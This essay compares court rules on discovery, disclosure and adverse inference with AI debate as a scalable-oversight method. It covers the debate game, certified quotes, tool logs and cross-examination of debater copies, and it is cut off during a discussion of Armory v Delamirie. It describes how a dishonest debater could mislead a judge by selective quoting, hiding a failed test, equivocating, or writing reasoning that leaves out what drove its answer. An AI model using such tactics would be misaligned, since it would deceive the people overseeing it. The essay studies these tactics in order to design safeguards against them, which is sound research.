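# Legal discovery, disclosure duties and adverse inference as models for AI debate

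## Evidence that only one side can show, in court and in AI debate

In AI debate, a method for training or supervising AI systems, two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The aim is to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Courts face a related problem because a party to a lawsuit often holds the documents that would prove its opponent's case. They deal with it through rules on legal discovery, disclosure duties and adverse inference. The problem arises in AI debate when a debater makes a false claim and the opponent, the judge or both cannot get the evidence against it. Courts have long experience of that situation, and some of their rules may help people who design debates.

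### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the version of the method that later work builds on. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and over many games each agent learns to raise its chance of winning. Some versions scale the reward to the judge's confidence. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, for example, a judge who is 75% sure of answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one.

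Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches, the weather in February or the merits of Hawaii. The agents are supposed to pick out the one line of argument that decides the question, and an agent that abandons its line loses. A short debate could therefore, in principle, settle a question far too large for the judge to work through.

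All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, an agent that lies makes it easy for its opponent to win. They hope that both agents would then try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. They consider the claim's truth an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each setting.

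Experiments since then have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models acting as judges mostly gained little and sometimes did worse. The paper's review of earlier work reports that debate has beaten consultancy, in which one expert argues alone and is right half the time, when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such a gap in information, debate has not consistently beaten a judge who simply answers the question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly reports that earlier experiments found smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic than in tasks with a hidden passage. So a good part of the evidence in favour of debate comes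 from cases where the debaters could show the judge something he had not seen.

### Evidence that the judge can see

A question may come with more material than any judge could read, such as an enormous image or the whole of the internet. Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small parts of it in their statements, such as one region of the image, on the condition that the revealed part cannot be a lie. In their example, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. The judge has no reason to prefer either answer, so the liar can expect to win about half the time, and an agent in training learns nothing about honesty from such games.

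The judge's ignorance does much less harm when both agents can show the evidence. Irving and colleagues ran one such experiment with images of handwritten digits. The agents saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a lying agent each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images.

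It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because their game let agents reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke. An honest agent could have disproved an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules did not allow this. Both agents could see that spot, and neither was hiding it.

### Short refutations

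A short refutation is a brief item that the judge can check and that shows a claim to be false. Complexity theorists call it a short witness, but that term could be confusing in a discussion of courts. For example, if the claim "all these records are dated 2020" is false, a single record with another date refutes it. It makes little difference to the judge whether there are ten records or ten million, provided that somebody can find that record and show it.

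Other false claims can be refuted briefly only through the back and forth of a debate. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers lie below some number so large that no judge could recount them. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about n rounds.

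Irving and colleagues write a debate of two statements as a formula:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Alice wins if there is some statement x such that, whatever reply y Bob makes, the judge still finds for her. Bob wins if he can answer every x with a reply that turns the judge against it. More rounds make the formula longer and widen the range of questions the judge can decide. If both sides play perfectly and the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the question, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can decide every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach that far. The formula lets Bob choose any reply y, so it cannot represent a reply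 that exists but that he has no way to obtain.

For some false claims there may be no such y. For example, a dishonest debater could simulate twenty years of wear on a machine, with a little randomness at every step, and present one run as typical. The debater could choose the random values so that each step looks plausible on its own but the overall outcome is extremely improbable. Sometimes the opponent could point to a quantity that drifts implausibly. Irving and colleagues, who raise the general problem of simulations with random steps, do not believe that such a giveaway always exists, and they leave open how to design a debate for these cases. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* adds the more everyday worry that a false idea may take a sentence to state and a slim textbook to refute, which gives a dishonest opponent a lot of material to pick at. One reply in the discussion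 there was that longer arguments really are less likely to be sound, so some suspicion of length is healthy. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it does little to help a debater whose long argument is correct.

### Three things a judge may lack

A judge may fail to reject a false claim because he has not seen a record that somebody could show him, such as a letter, a test result or a passage in a story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) studied debates over this kind of evidence, in which the debaters had read a short story that the judge had not. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked the quotes as verbatim, so the judge did not have to take a debater's word for what the story contained.

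Both debaters in that experiment had the whole story and the judge did not, so either debater could quote a line that refuted the other's claim. In discovery disputes, by contrast, usually only one party holds the record. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) formally defines a debate of this kind, in which one agent receives the decisive item, its opponent does not, and a verifier decides. Its concern is whether the first agent can keep the item private from an opponent and a verifier who may cooperate, which is almost the reverse of a court's concern.

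A debater may also know things that it has never written down and that the judge does not know. Michael and colleagues mention the honed intuition of experts, knowledge of a language, and patterns that a system has absorbed from a very large number of examples. The debater may be unable to state such knowledge briefly or justify it. The judge can question the debater, but there is no document to hand over and nothing to check the answers against.

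Finally, the refutation may be one that nobody has found. *The limits of AI safety via debate* gives the example of a dispute over nature and nurture, where a debater might need evidence that does not exist yet, from studies running over several generations. In other cases, both debaters can read the flawed argument, but neither can find the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists a solution to it among the things that debate still needs.

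These situations can look identical to the judge, because in each one a claim goes unrefuted, but they call for different remedies. A party can obey a disclosure order only if it has the evidence requested, and a judge who treats silence as a sign of guilt assumes that the silent party had something to say.

### A lawsuit over a maintenance log

Suppose a packaging machine crushes a warehouse worker's hand. She sues the company that runs the warehouse, claiming it skipped the machine's monthly inspections for a year. The company denies this. Its mechanics kept a maintenance log that would probably settle the matter, but nobody outside the company has read it.

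*Discovery* is the stage before trial in which a party can compel its opponent to hand over documents and answer questions. English lawyers call the document part disclosure. The worker's lawyer can use discovery to demand the log and to ask the chief mechanic when he last inspected the machine.

A *disclosure duty* requires a party to hand over or reveal specified evidence without waiting for a request for each item. If the company has a disclosure duty that covers maintenance records, the company must produce the log even if the worker's lawyer doesn't know it exists.

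*Spoliation* is the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Shredding the log after the accident is the obvious example, but a company might face the same complaint if it carelessly let a contractor throw the log away.

A *sanction* is a penalty that a court imposes for breaking a procedural duty. The company might have to pay the legal costs that its refusal caused, and in an extreme case it might lose the lawsuit.

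To draw an *adverse inference* is to conclude something against a party because it failed to produce evidence that one would expect it to have. In this case, the court might conclude that the log would have shown the missed inspections.

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the question. In an ordinary negligence claim, that side is the worker. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) distinguishes the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the judge. It also describes cases in which the burden shifts, so the plaintiff need only prove the harm and the defendant must show that it took proper care.

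These rules differ in how much they add to what the court knows. Discovery and disclosure duties are meant to give the worker the log, though her lawyer still has to find the revealing page and present it, just as a debater would have to find and quote the right line of a story. Sanctions add no information, but they discourage refusal. With an adverse inference, the court never sees the log and instead infers its contents from the company's failure to produce it. That inference is only as good as the assumption that a company with nothing damaging in its log would have produced it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the court remains unsure, so the court doesn't need a view about the log's contents.

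The log corresponds to the reply y in the debate game, and Alice has it in her filing cabinet. This is better than the case of the hidden coin, because Alice could reveal the evidence and a rule might make her do so. But the lawsuit could just as easily depend on something nobody recorded. The chief mechanic may have felt for weeks, from the sound of the machine, that a part was failing. Questions before trial might draw some of that out of him, depending on his memory and candour. Or the machine may have failed for a reason that no engineer on either side has identified, and then no court order will produce the explanation.

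### Where the comparison already exists

Irving and colleagues, who first proposed AI debate, call arguments between humans a useful analogy and single out legal arguments, in which domain experts explain details to judges or juries who know nothing of the field. They suggest that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. One difference they point to is that their agents choose what to argue for, and may even choose the same answer, so no agent has to defend a falsehood. Later experiments have often removed this choice. Michael and colleagues, for instance, assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one to measure whether judges could tell which was right, which makes the debate more like a court case.

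The most direct comparison with legal rules dates from July 2020 and concerns the American law of evidence. Trials resemble debates in that the stakes are high and a human makes the final decision about the facts. American courts generally admit relevant evidence, but with many exceptions, a large number of which exist because jurors make predictable mistakes. A court may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its value. Other rules limit the use of out-of-court statements, or the use of a person's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it. The suggestion for AI debate was to train debaters to avoid the corresponding kinds of argument, or to have a mediator screen them out before the judge reads them. These rules all concern admissibility, meaning what a party may put before the person who decides. Discovery, which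 concerns what a party must give its opponent, came up only in the discussion that followed, in a passing remark that its standards are even more liberal than those for admitting evidence.

Michael and colleagues come closer to the problem of the missing log in a short passage on litigation. They list "trial by ambush" among the standard criticisms of the adversarial system, meaning that advocates keep much of their evidence secret before trial and benefit from their opponent's lack of preparation. They do not discuss the rules courts use to try to prevent this. They suggest instead that differences in skill or access to information may disappear if the same model argues both sides. This is persuasive for whatever the model learned in training, but less so if one copy has opened a file, run a test or talked to a user during the debate and the other has not.

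Other work mostly mentions the connection between law and AI debate without developing it. *Law Informs Code* (2022) notes that adversarial debate is fundamental to legal processes and lists AI debate among several lines of research that might benefit from work on law. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which aims to recruit social scientists, names law as an adjacent field. Researchers in a neighbouring area use language models to simulate trials. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a model playing the plaintiff presents each piece of evidence and explains what it should prove, a second model raises objections, and a third, playing the judge, may ask further questions. This procedure begins only once a party has presented its evidence, so it doesn't cover discovery, which matters most for evidence that a party would rather withhold.

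Few sources directly compare legal disclosure with AI debate, and there appears to be no full account of how discovery, sanctions or adverse inference would work there. Much of the comparison therefore has to draw on legal rules and evidence of how they perform, economic models of when people reveal what they know, and experiments on debates in which the judge cannot see everything.

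## The case for compelling disclosure

The company in the lawsuit over the crushed hand would want the court to see its maintenance log if the log showed twelve on-time inspections, but not if it had a year of blank pages. A debater rewarded only for winning has the same incentive to present evidence that supports its answer and withhold evidence that undermines it. This does little harm when both debaters can reach the same evidence, because each can present what the other leaves out. When the opponent cannot reach the evidence, nothing in the debate game makes up for what is withheld, but an order to hand it over would.

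The formula for a debate of two statements shows where such an order would act. In ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), Bob may answer Alice's statement x with any reply y. Suppose he can use only the evidence within his reach, and let Y be the set of replies that this evidence allows. Alice now wins if

∃x ∀y ∈ Y H(q, x, y)

A false x can meet this condition because the reply that would refute it lies outside Y. Let D be the replies that Alice's own records would support. If a rule makes her hand over those records, Bob can choose from Y ∪ D instead of Y, and her false claim fails if D contains at least one refutation that the judge can check. An honest Alice risks less because a true claim has no sound refutation, though Bob might find a misleading page in her records and use it against her. Compulsion also lets the judge see the evidence, whereas with an adverse inference he can only guess at it.

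### Discovery in American federal courts

According to *Discovery Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, pretrial discovery is meant to advance fact-finding and reduce surprise at trial without the costs and delays of involving a judge. The parties run most of the process themselves and go to the court when they disagree. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the rules that govern discovery. An amended version of Rule 26, which sets out the general duties, took effect in December 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025*, 2025).

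Discovery begins with a planning conference between the parties. Within 14 days of the conference, each side must make its *initial disclosures* under Rule 26(a), without waiting for a request. Each side must name the people and provide or describe the documents that it may use to support its claims or defences. The worker must also show how she calculated her damages, and the company must show any insurance policy that might pay them. Neither side can withhold its disclosures because it is still investigating or because the other side has disclosed nothing yet.

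Rule 26(a) requires initial disclosure only of evidence a party "may use". The company has no plans to use a log with blank pages, so it does not have to volunteer the log. Initial disclosure protects the worker from surprise evidence at trial but does little to prevent concealment. An AI debate that only required debaters to show their exhibits before opening statements would have the same weakness.

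The rule requires more disclosure from paid expert witnesses. If the company hires an engineer to testify that the machine was safe, he must normally sign a report at least 90 days before trial. The report must give all his opinions and the reasons for them, his fee, and the other cases he has testified in over the past four years. It must also contain the facts or data he *considered* in forming his opinions, which may include a test result that he looked at and decided to leave out. A debater is more like an expert witness than a warehouse company, so this may be the most useful part of Rule 26(a) for people who design debates.

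Rule 26(b)(1) limits how much the worker may ask for. It allows discovery of any matter that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case, even if the material would not be admissible at trial. Proportionality depends on the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, the parties' resources, their relative access to the information, how much the discovery would help resolve the dispute, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. The log easily passes this test because it is one binder that only the company has and it could decide the case. A demand for every email that any mechanic sent in ten years would be less likely to pass. If the company says that some electronic records are too costly to retrieve, it has to prove this, and even then the court can order it to produce them for good cause.

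To get the log, the worker's lawyer sends a request under Rule 34. He must describe what he wants with "reasonable particularity", but he may ask for a category, such as all inspection and repair records for this machine, so he can obtain a log he has never heard of. The company normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. It must produce documents as it ordinarily keeps them or sort them to match the request, which makes it harder to hide a revealing page among irrelevant ones. The lawyer can also ask to inspect and test the machine.

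Some of what the company knows may not be in any document, so the worker's lawyer can also take *depositions*, questioning people under oath before trial while an officer records the answers. Rule 30 normally allows each side ten depositions, each limited to one day of seven hours. The company's lawyer may object to a question, but the witness generally still has to answer unless the lawyer tells them not to, which is allowed only to protect a privilege, to enforce a limit set by the court, or to ask the court to end or limit the deposition. The worker's lawyer can also name the company itself as the witness and list the topics for questioning. The company must then choose somebody to testify about everything it knows or can reasonably find out on those topics, including events that person did not witness.

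A deposition commits a witness to an account before he knows which parts of it will matter. If the chief mechanic testifies at trial that he inspected the machine in March, the lawyer can read out a deposition in which he said he was on leave until April. The commitment is imperfect, because a witness who asks in time to review the transcript gets 30 days to change his answers, provided he lists the changes and his reasons.

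*Privilege* allows a party to withhold some relevant material, such as confidential communications with its lawyer. A related protection covers documents that a party or its lawyer prepares for the litigation. The opponent can overcome that protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the documents and cannot get their equivalent without undue hardship, but the court must still protect the lawyer's own thoughts about the case. The mechanics' log has no such protection because they kept it to run a warehouse. A memo in which the company's lawyer lists the weak points of its defence would almost certainly be protected.

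A party that withholds a document as privileged must still disclose that the document exists. Rule 26(b)(5) requires the party to claim the privilege openly and describe what it is withholding in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. The worker's lawyer then knows that there is a memo, who wrote it and when, and can ask the court to decide whether the privilege applies.

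### Duties that do not wait for a request

All of this depends on the opponent thinking of the right category and asking for it. Some disclosure duties instead place the burden on the party that has the evidence.

American prosecutors have a duty of this kind. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brady v. State of Maryland* (1963) that a prosecutor violates due process by suppressing evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. The holding concerned evidence that the accused had requested, but later decisions dropped that condition. The Court also repeated an earlier ruling that prosecutors may not let false evidence stand, even if they did not solicit it. In a debate, the equivalent would be a duty to correct a false impression that helps one's own side.

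The reasoning behind *Brady* fits AI debate less well than the rule does. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted an inscription in the Department of Justice, according to which the United States wins its point whenever its citizens receive justice in court. On this view a prosecutor can lose a case and still win, which is impossible for a debater in a zero-sum game. A designer who rewarded the debater for helping its opponent would be running a different game. *Brady* also leaves prosecutors to estimate how much a document would have hurt their case, even though they want to win. This is because *United States v. Bagley* (1985) treated evidence as material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result. A debate rule would do better to name categories that software can recognise, such as every search result, than to ask a debater which results matter.

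English civil courts impose a similar duty on ordinary litigants. Under Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a court may order *standard disclosure*. Each party must then disclose the documents it relies on, those that damage its own case, and those that damage or support another party's case. It must make a reasonable search for them, considering factors such as the number of documents and the cost of retrieval. It then provides a list, states how far it searched, and certifies that it understands the duty and has carried it out to the best of its knowledge. If another relevant document turns up later, it must tell the other parties immediately. Under such an order, the warehouse company would have to list its log even if the worker had not thought to ask for it.

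The rules for England's specialist business courts go further. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, a party must disclose "known adverse documents" even if the court orders no disclosure. These are documents that the party actually knows about, that are or were within its control, and that contradict or materially damage its version of events or support its opponent's. Privileged documents are exempt, and the duty requires no new search. A party that knows such a document exists but cannot find it must disclose that fact, so the other side at least learns that the evidence existed.

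A duty based on knowledge needs a rule for what an organisation knows. *Practice Direction 57AD* treats a company as aware of a document if anyone with responsibility for the events, or for the conduct of the case, is aware of it. The company must also take reasonable steps to check with people who had such responsibility but have left. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Mr Justice Smith held that this means asking the people who were actually involved fairly specific questions about the issues, not just asking senior managers general ones. The same difficulty could arise with an AI debater that delegates work to other agents. If a helper finds a damaging document and leaves it out of its report, the debater may not know of it, so a disclosure rule for debates would have to cover the helpers too.

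In a debate, a duty to answer requests could fail if Bob can't guess what Alice has, and an automatic duty to disclose could fail if Alice ignores it. In experiments that assign one debater the wrong answer, that debater is dishonest by design. The automatic duty is more promising when someone other than Alice keeps a record of what she has seen.

### Certified quotes, tool logs and written reasoning

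The closest thing to a documentary exhibit in existing debates is the *certified quote*, a marked verbatim excerpt that debaters used in the reading experiment by Michael and colleagues. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story in each round. A panel showed the quotes in story order, which helped the judge see how they fitted together.

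Judges in that experiment picked the right answer in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies. The consultant could quote twice as much per turn as either debater, yet the debates used only 61% as much quoted evidence overall. An opponent who could choose what to quote therefore seems to have helped judges more than extra quotes from one side. The comparison does not measure the value of certification, because the judges had certified quotes in both conditions. When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

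Their scoring rule also works as a crude form of proportionality. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability he finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times he chose to continue the debate. Another round was worth its cost only if he expected it to improve the first term by more than 0.05. For a judge with 70% on the right answer, that means a rise to about 72.5%. Without some such limit the debaters could eventually reveal the whole story, and the experiment would no longer show whether debate helps a judge who can read only a little.

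A certified quote is authentic, but certification doesn't help against misleading selection if only one debater has the source. In the reading experiment, Bob could answer a misleading quote with the sentence that followed it only because he had seen the story. When a party in an American court presents only part of a deposition, Rule 32(a)(6) lets the opponent require that party to introduce any other parts that in fairness belong with it. The opponent can use that rule well only if he has the full transcript.

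The counterpart of a Rule 34 request would therefore give Bob the whole source, while the judge would see only the certified excerpts that the two debaters select. English business courts divide the material similarly at the start of a case. Parties give each other copies of their key documents, but under *Practice Direction 57AD* they file the list with the court and must not file the documents. This division is attractive for AI debate because the opponent can read a great deal quickly and the judge cannot.

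Production would be most useful for *tool logs*, the records of what a system does when it searches the web, opens a file or runs a program. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a piece of software is safe to install. Alice runs forty tests, sees one serious failure, and accurately quotes the output of a test that passed. If Bob can request the log of all her tests on the software, he will find the failure and can quote it to the judge. This would apply to debaters the rule that expert witnesses must disclose what they considered.

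A debate could compel disclosure better than a court in one respect, because the software that runs it can record each tool call as it happens, in a log that the debater cannot edit. In court, the warehouse company searches its own filing cabinets, and the worker's lawyer has to rely largely on its honesty and its fear of sanctions. The log's scope could follow the English definition of a document in *Practice Direction 57AD*, which includes hidden metadata and "deleted" electronic information. If Alice can read a temporary file and delete it without leaving a trace, Bob's right to her log is much less useful.

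Some material should probably be withheld from the opponent, such as a patient's medical record, a company's trade secrets, or instructions for something dangerous. Under Rule 26(c), a judge can forbid disclosure, restrict who attends a deposition, or allow a trade secret to be revealed only in a specified way. In England, the Ministry of Justice's rules let the court inspect a disputed document to decide whether a party may withhold it. A debate could similarly send the medical record to a separate checker, who would tell the judge whether Alice had described it fairly. But if nobody checked claims for such protection, a dishonest debater would use them to hide evidence against it. A debater should at least have to state that it is withholding something and describe what kind of thing it is, as Rule 26(b)(5) requires of litigants.

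Debaters could also be required to produce the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If Alice's included the sentence "test 23 failed, so I should keep the discussion on performance", Bob would hardly need any other evidence. The nearest equivalent in court would be a lawyer's private notes, which get the strongest protection under the American rules. The usual justification is that lawyers could not prepare a case properly if their opponents could read their candid thoughts about it. This is less persuasive for a debater, which has no client to protect and exists only to inform the judge.

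The more serious objection is that written reasoning may not accurately record how a model reached its answer. The mechanics' log is useful evidence because they wrote it for their own purposes, before anyone planned to sue. A model's reasoning might leave out what led to the answer, or include a justification that played no part in it. Bob gains less from obtaining the reasoning when it reveals less about what the model is doing.

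Compelling disclosure could make this worse. If Alice loses debates because Bob quotes her reasoning, training will favour versions of Alice that write nothing damaging, much as a company that has been through a bad lawsuit tells its staff to be careful in emails. This pressure affects tool logs less, because the software records any test Alice runs, even if she doesn't write that it failed. She could still avoid running a test whose result might hurt her case, and no disclosure rule would make her run it.

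### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Researchers have worked out a counterpart to the deposition in some detail. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people stood in for AI debaters and argued about short but tricky physics problems. The aim was for a judge to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. The researchers then made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, which exposed another trick.

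In their example, an iceberg containing a large bubble of air floats in a tub of water. Alice, the dishonest debater, says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that any water spills, because the air was also taking up space below the waterline. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but no such increase occurs. Alice says she meant only the ice when Bob challenges the increase, and both the ice and the air when he challenges the spill.

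In general, Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y, where X is true in one sense and implies Y in another. Bob could explain this to the judge, but his argument is limited to 250 characters, and the judge may not follow it. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably even for a concept as simple as displacement.

*Cross-examination of a copy* prevents Alice from deciding what an earlier statement meant after she has seen Bob's challenge to it. Bob selects something she wrote earlier and asks a question about it in up to 200 characters. The system restores a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing that text, so the copy has no access to the later debate. The copy replies in up to 200 characters. Bob may ask fresh copies the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show. The judge reads only the question and the chosen answer,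 which take the place of an argument from Bob, so the other answers take up none of the judge's time.

Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or of ice alone. If the copies usually say ice alone, Bob attacks the step from the displacement to the spill and shows the judge the answer. If they usually say ice and air, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If a copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, Bob can rephrase the question to address the copy's complaint and, if that fails, show the judge that Alice is being evasive. Rule 37(a)(4) of the federal rules similarly treats an evasive answer as a failure to answer.

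Alice's copies cannot coordinate. A copy doesn't know which part of her argument Bob will attack, so it can't pick the meaning that suits her defence. If the copies agree on a meaning, Alice is committed to it before the attack; otherwise, Bob can show the judge two conflicting answers. An honest debater should have less trouble, because one meaning supports her whole argument.

Barnes and colleagues also give a numerical example. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. It supports this by claiming that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". That is true if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, only 7 is left. A copy of the debater answers that it means greater than 5 and up to 10, and the honest debater can then challenge the false count directly.

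This has an advantage over a deposition because Bob can wait until he sees what matters and then question a copy of Alice saved before she knew. The worker's lawyer must decide what to ask the chief mechanic months before trial, when the lawyer may not know which details will matter. Nor can anyone coach Alice's copy before Bob questions it. Human debaters have no saved copies, so Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers after seeing only the early part of the debate. A reader who proposed a version with yes-or-no questions noticed that two honest partners could answer a sufficiently obscure question differently.

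AI debaters may have the same problem. If an honest debater gives a clear answer 95% of the time and a muddled one 5% of the time, and the answers are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one muddled answer about 40% of the time. A dishonest questioner who can choose which answer to show will show that one. Requiring the questioner to report how often each answer came up would reduce the problem, on the same principle as the rule on partial use of depositions.

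Barnes and colleagues raise a stranger difficulty, which is that a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though all of them are the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates can't secretly agree on a move, but they lose unless they all choose the same one. They think this game has no equilibrium, so training might be unstable. To show that cross-examination helps in practice, they offer several promising examples, which are much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

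### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, ordinary debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination raises this to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it.

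An example shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a university has 2ⁿ exams and three time slots, and no student may have two exams in the same slot. A short program can report whether two given exams share a student. Alice claims that a workable timetable exists. If n is 100, the number of exams has 31 digits, so she can't show the judge the whole timetable. In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask for the slot of one exam and then of another. But Alice remembers her answers and can choose each new slot to avoid a clash with the earlier ones. She may not run out of choices until Bob has asked about far more exams than a debate has room for.

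Now suppose Bob can question separate copies of Alice, each restored to the moment when she made her claim. If no workable timetable exists and the copies all answer from a single timetable, it must put two exams with a common student in the same slot. Bob asks one copy about the first exam and another copy about the second, and neither copy knows what the other was asked. He shows the judge the two answers, and the judge runs the short program once. If the copies instead make up their answers as they go, Bob asks several of them about the same exam until two disagree. In both cases, Bob can refute Alice's claim with a few words of testimony, even though the timetable is too large for anyone to write down.

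Barnes and colleagues make the argument with a long computation whose intermediate states are too big for the judge to read. Alice, the liar, describes a halfway state vaguely, so that one reading fits the first half of the computation and another fits the second. Asking her for details within the debate doesn't solve the problem, because there may be exponentially many readings. With cross-examination, her opponent Bob can proceed as if she had written down every state in full at the beginning.

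This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob has to find the clashing exams among all 2ⁿ, and no real system could do that by brute force. It also assumes that Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows.

### What two copies can still disclose

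If that is true, much of the case for discovery between debaters disappears. Discovery moves evidence from one party to the other. When Alice and Bob are copies of one model with the same documents, Bob can already make every reply that Alice's records would support. D lies inside Y, so Y ∪ D is Y, and an order to produce adds nothing. The federal rules similarly make the parties' relative access to information a factor in proportionality, and they require courts to limit discovery that a party could obtain more easily elsewhere. The important information gap in such a debate is between the debaters and the judge. The judge needs a reason to believe one of them, and certified quotes can provide it where there is a source to quote.

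This objection holds for what the model learned in training, but not for what each copy has found out since. Two copies that know the same chemistry can still have seen different test results. The difference in what they know grows as each does more work with tools, and it is larger still if the debaters are different models. Even when both debaters know the same thing, that doesn't help the judge if all he sees is Alice asserting it and Bob denying it. A test log marked as authentic gives him something to check.

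The operator of a debate could often skip requests and copy each tool result into both debaters' contexts as it arrives. Courts cannot do this because the parties own their files. Copying the results would be simpler than any version of Rule 34, since Bob would not have to guess what to ask for and Alice could not refuse. It would not work for material that one debater has to keep confidential, or for evidence from tools that the operator cannot monitor. Very long records could also be a problem, although the opponent could search an archive of them instead of reading everything.

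Private evidence also limits what cross-examination can achieve. Bob can no longer predict the copies' answers, because they know something that he doesn't. If Alice has decided to hide the failure and Bob asks how many tests she ran, every copy from that point on can see that "one, and it passed" is the convenient answer. They can all tell the same lie without coordinating. Questioning forces Alice to commit to an account, but it doesn't show that the account is false. The worker's lawyer would have the same problem with a chief mechanic who calmly swore that he had inspected the machine every month. Rule 30 lets her lawyer request that the company produce documents at its deposition, so that he can put the log in front of its witness. Bob similarly needs Alice's tool log so that he can show the judge her answer next to the record of all forty tests.

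## The case for drawing adverse inferences from silence

Bob needs Alice's tool log because the judge might otherwise take her word for what is in it. Suppose the judge knows that Alice has tested the software and could quote any of the results. If she claims the software is safe but shows him no results, he can conclude that they were bad. If this works, a sceptical judge doesn't need discovery, because Alice would show good results without an order and would gain nothing by hiding bad ones.

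In the formula ∃x ∀y ∈ Y H(q, x, y), disclosure enlarges Y, the set of replies open to Bob. Scepticism instead changes H, the judge's verdict, so that Alice's statement about a record loses unless she shows the record. Bob doesn't have to obtain anything, but the judge needs some reason to think the record exists.

### A jewel, a wife and thirty job applications

Courts have drawn inferences of this kind for centuries. A classic English example is *Armory v Delamirie*, which the Court of King's Bench decided on 31 July 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh it. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence, and when the boy refused and asked for his jewel back, the apprentice handed him the empty socket. The boy sued for the jewel's value, which nobody could assess without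 the stones.

Several jewellers testified about the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. According to the case report reprinted in the Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, the Chief Justice told the jury to "presume the strongest against him" unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was of lower quality. The jury awarded the boy the value of the best jewels.

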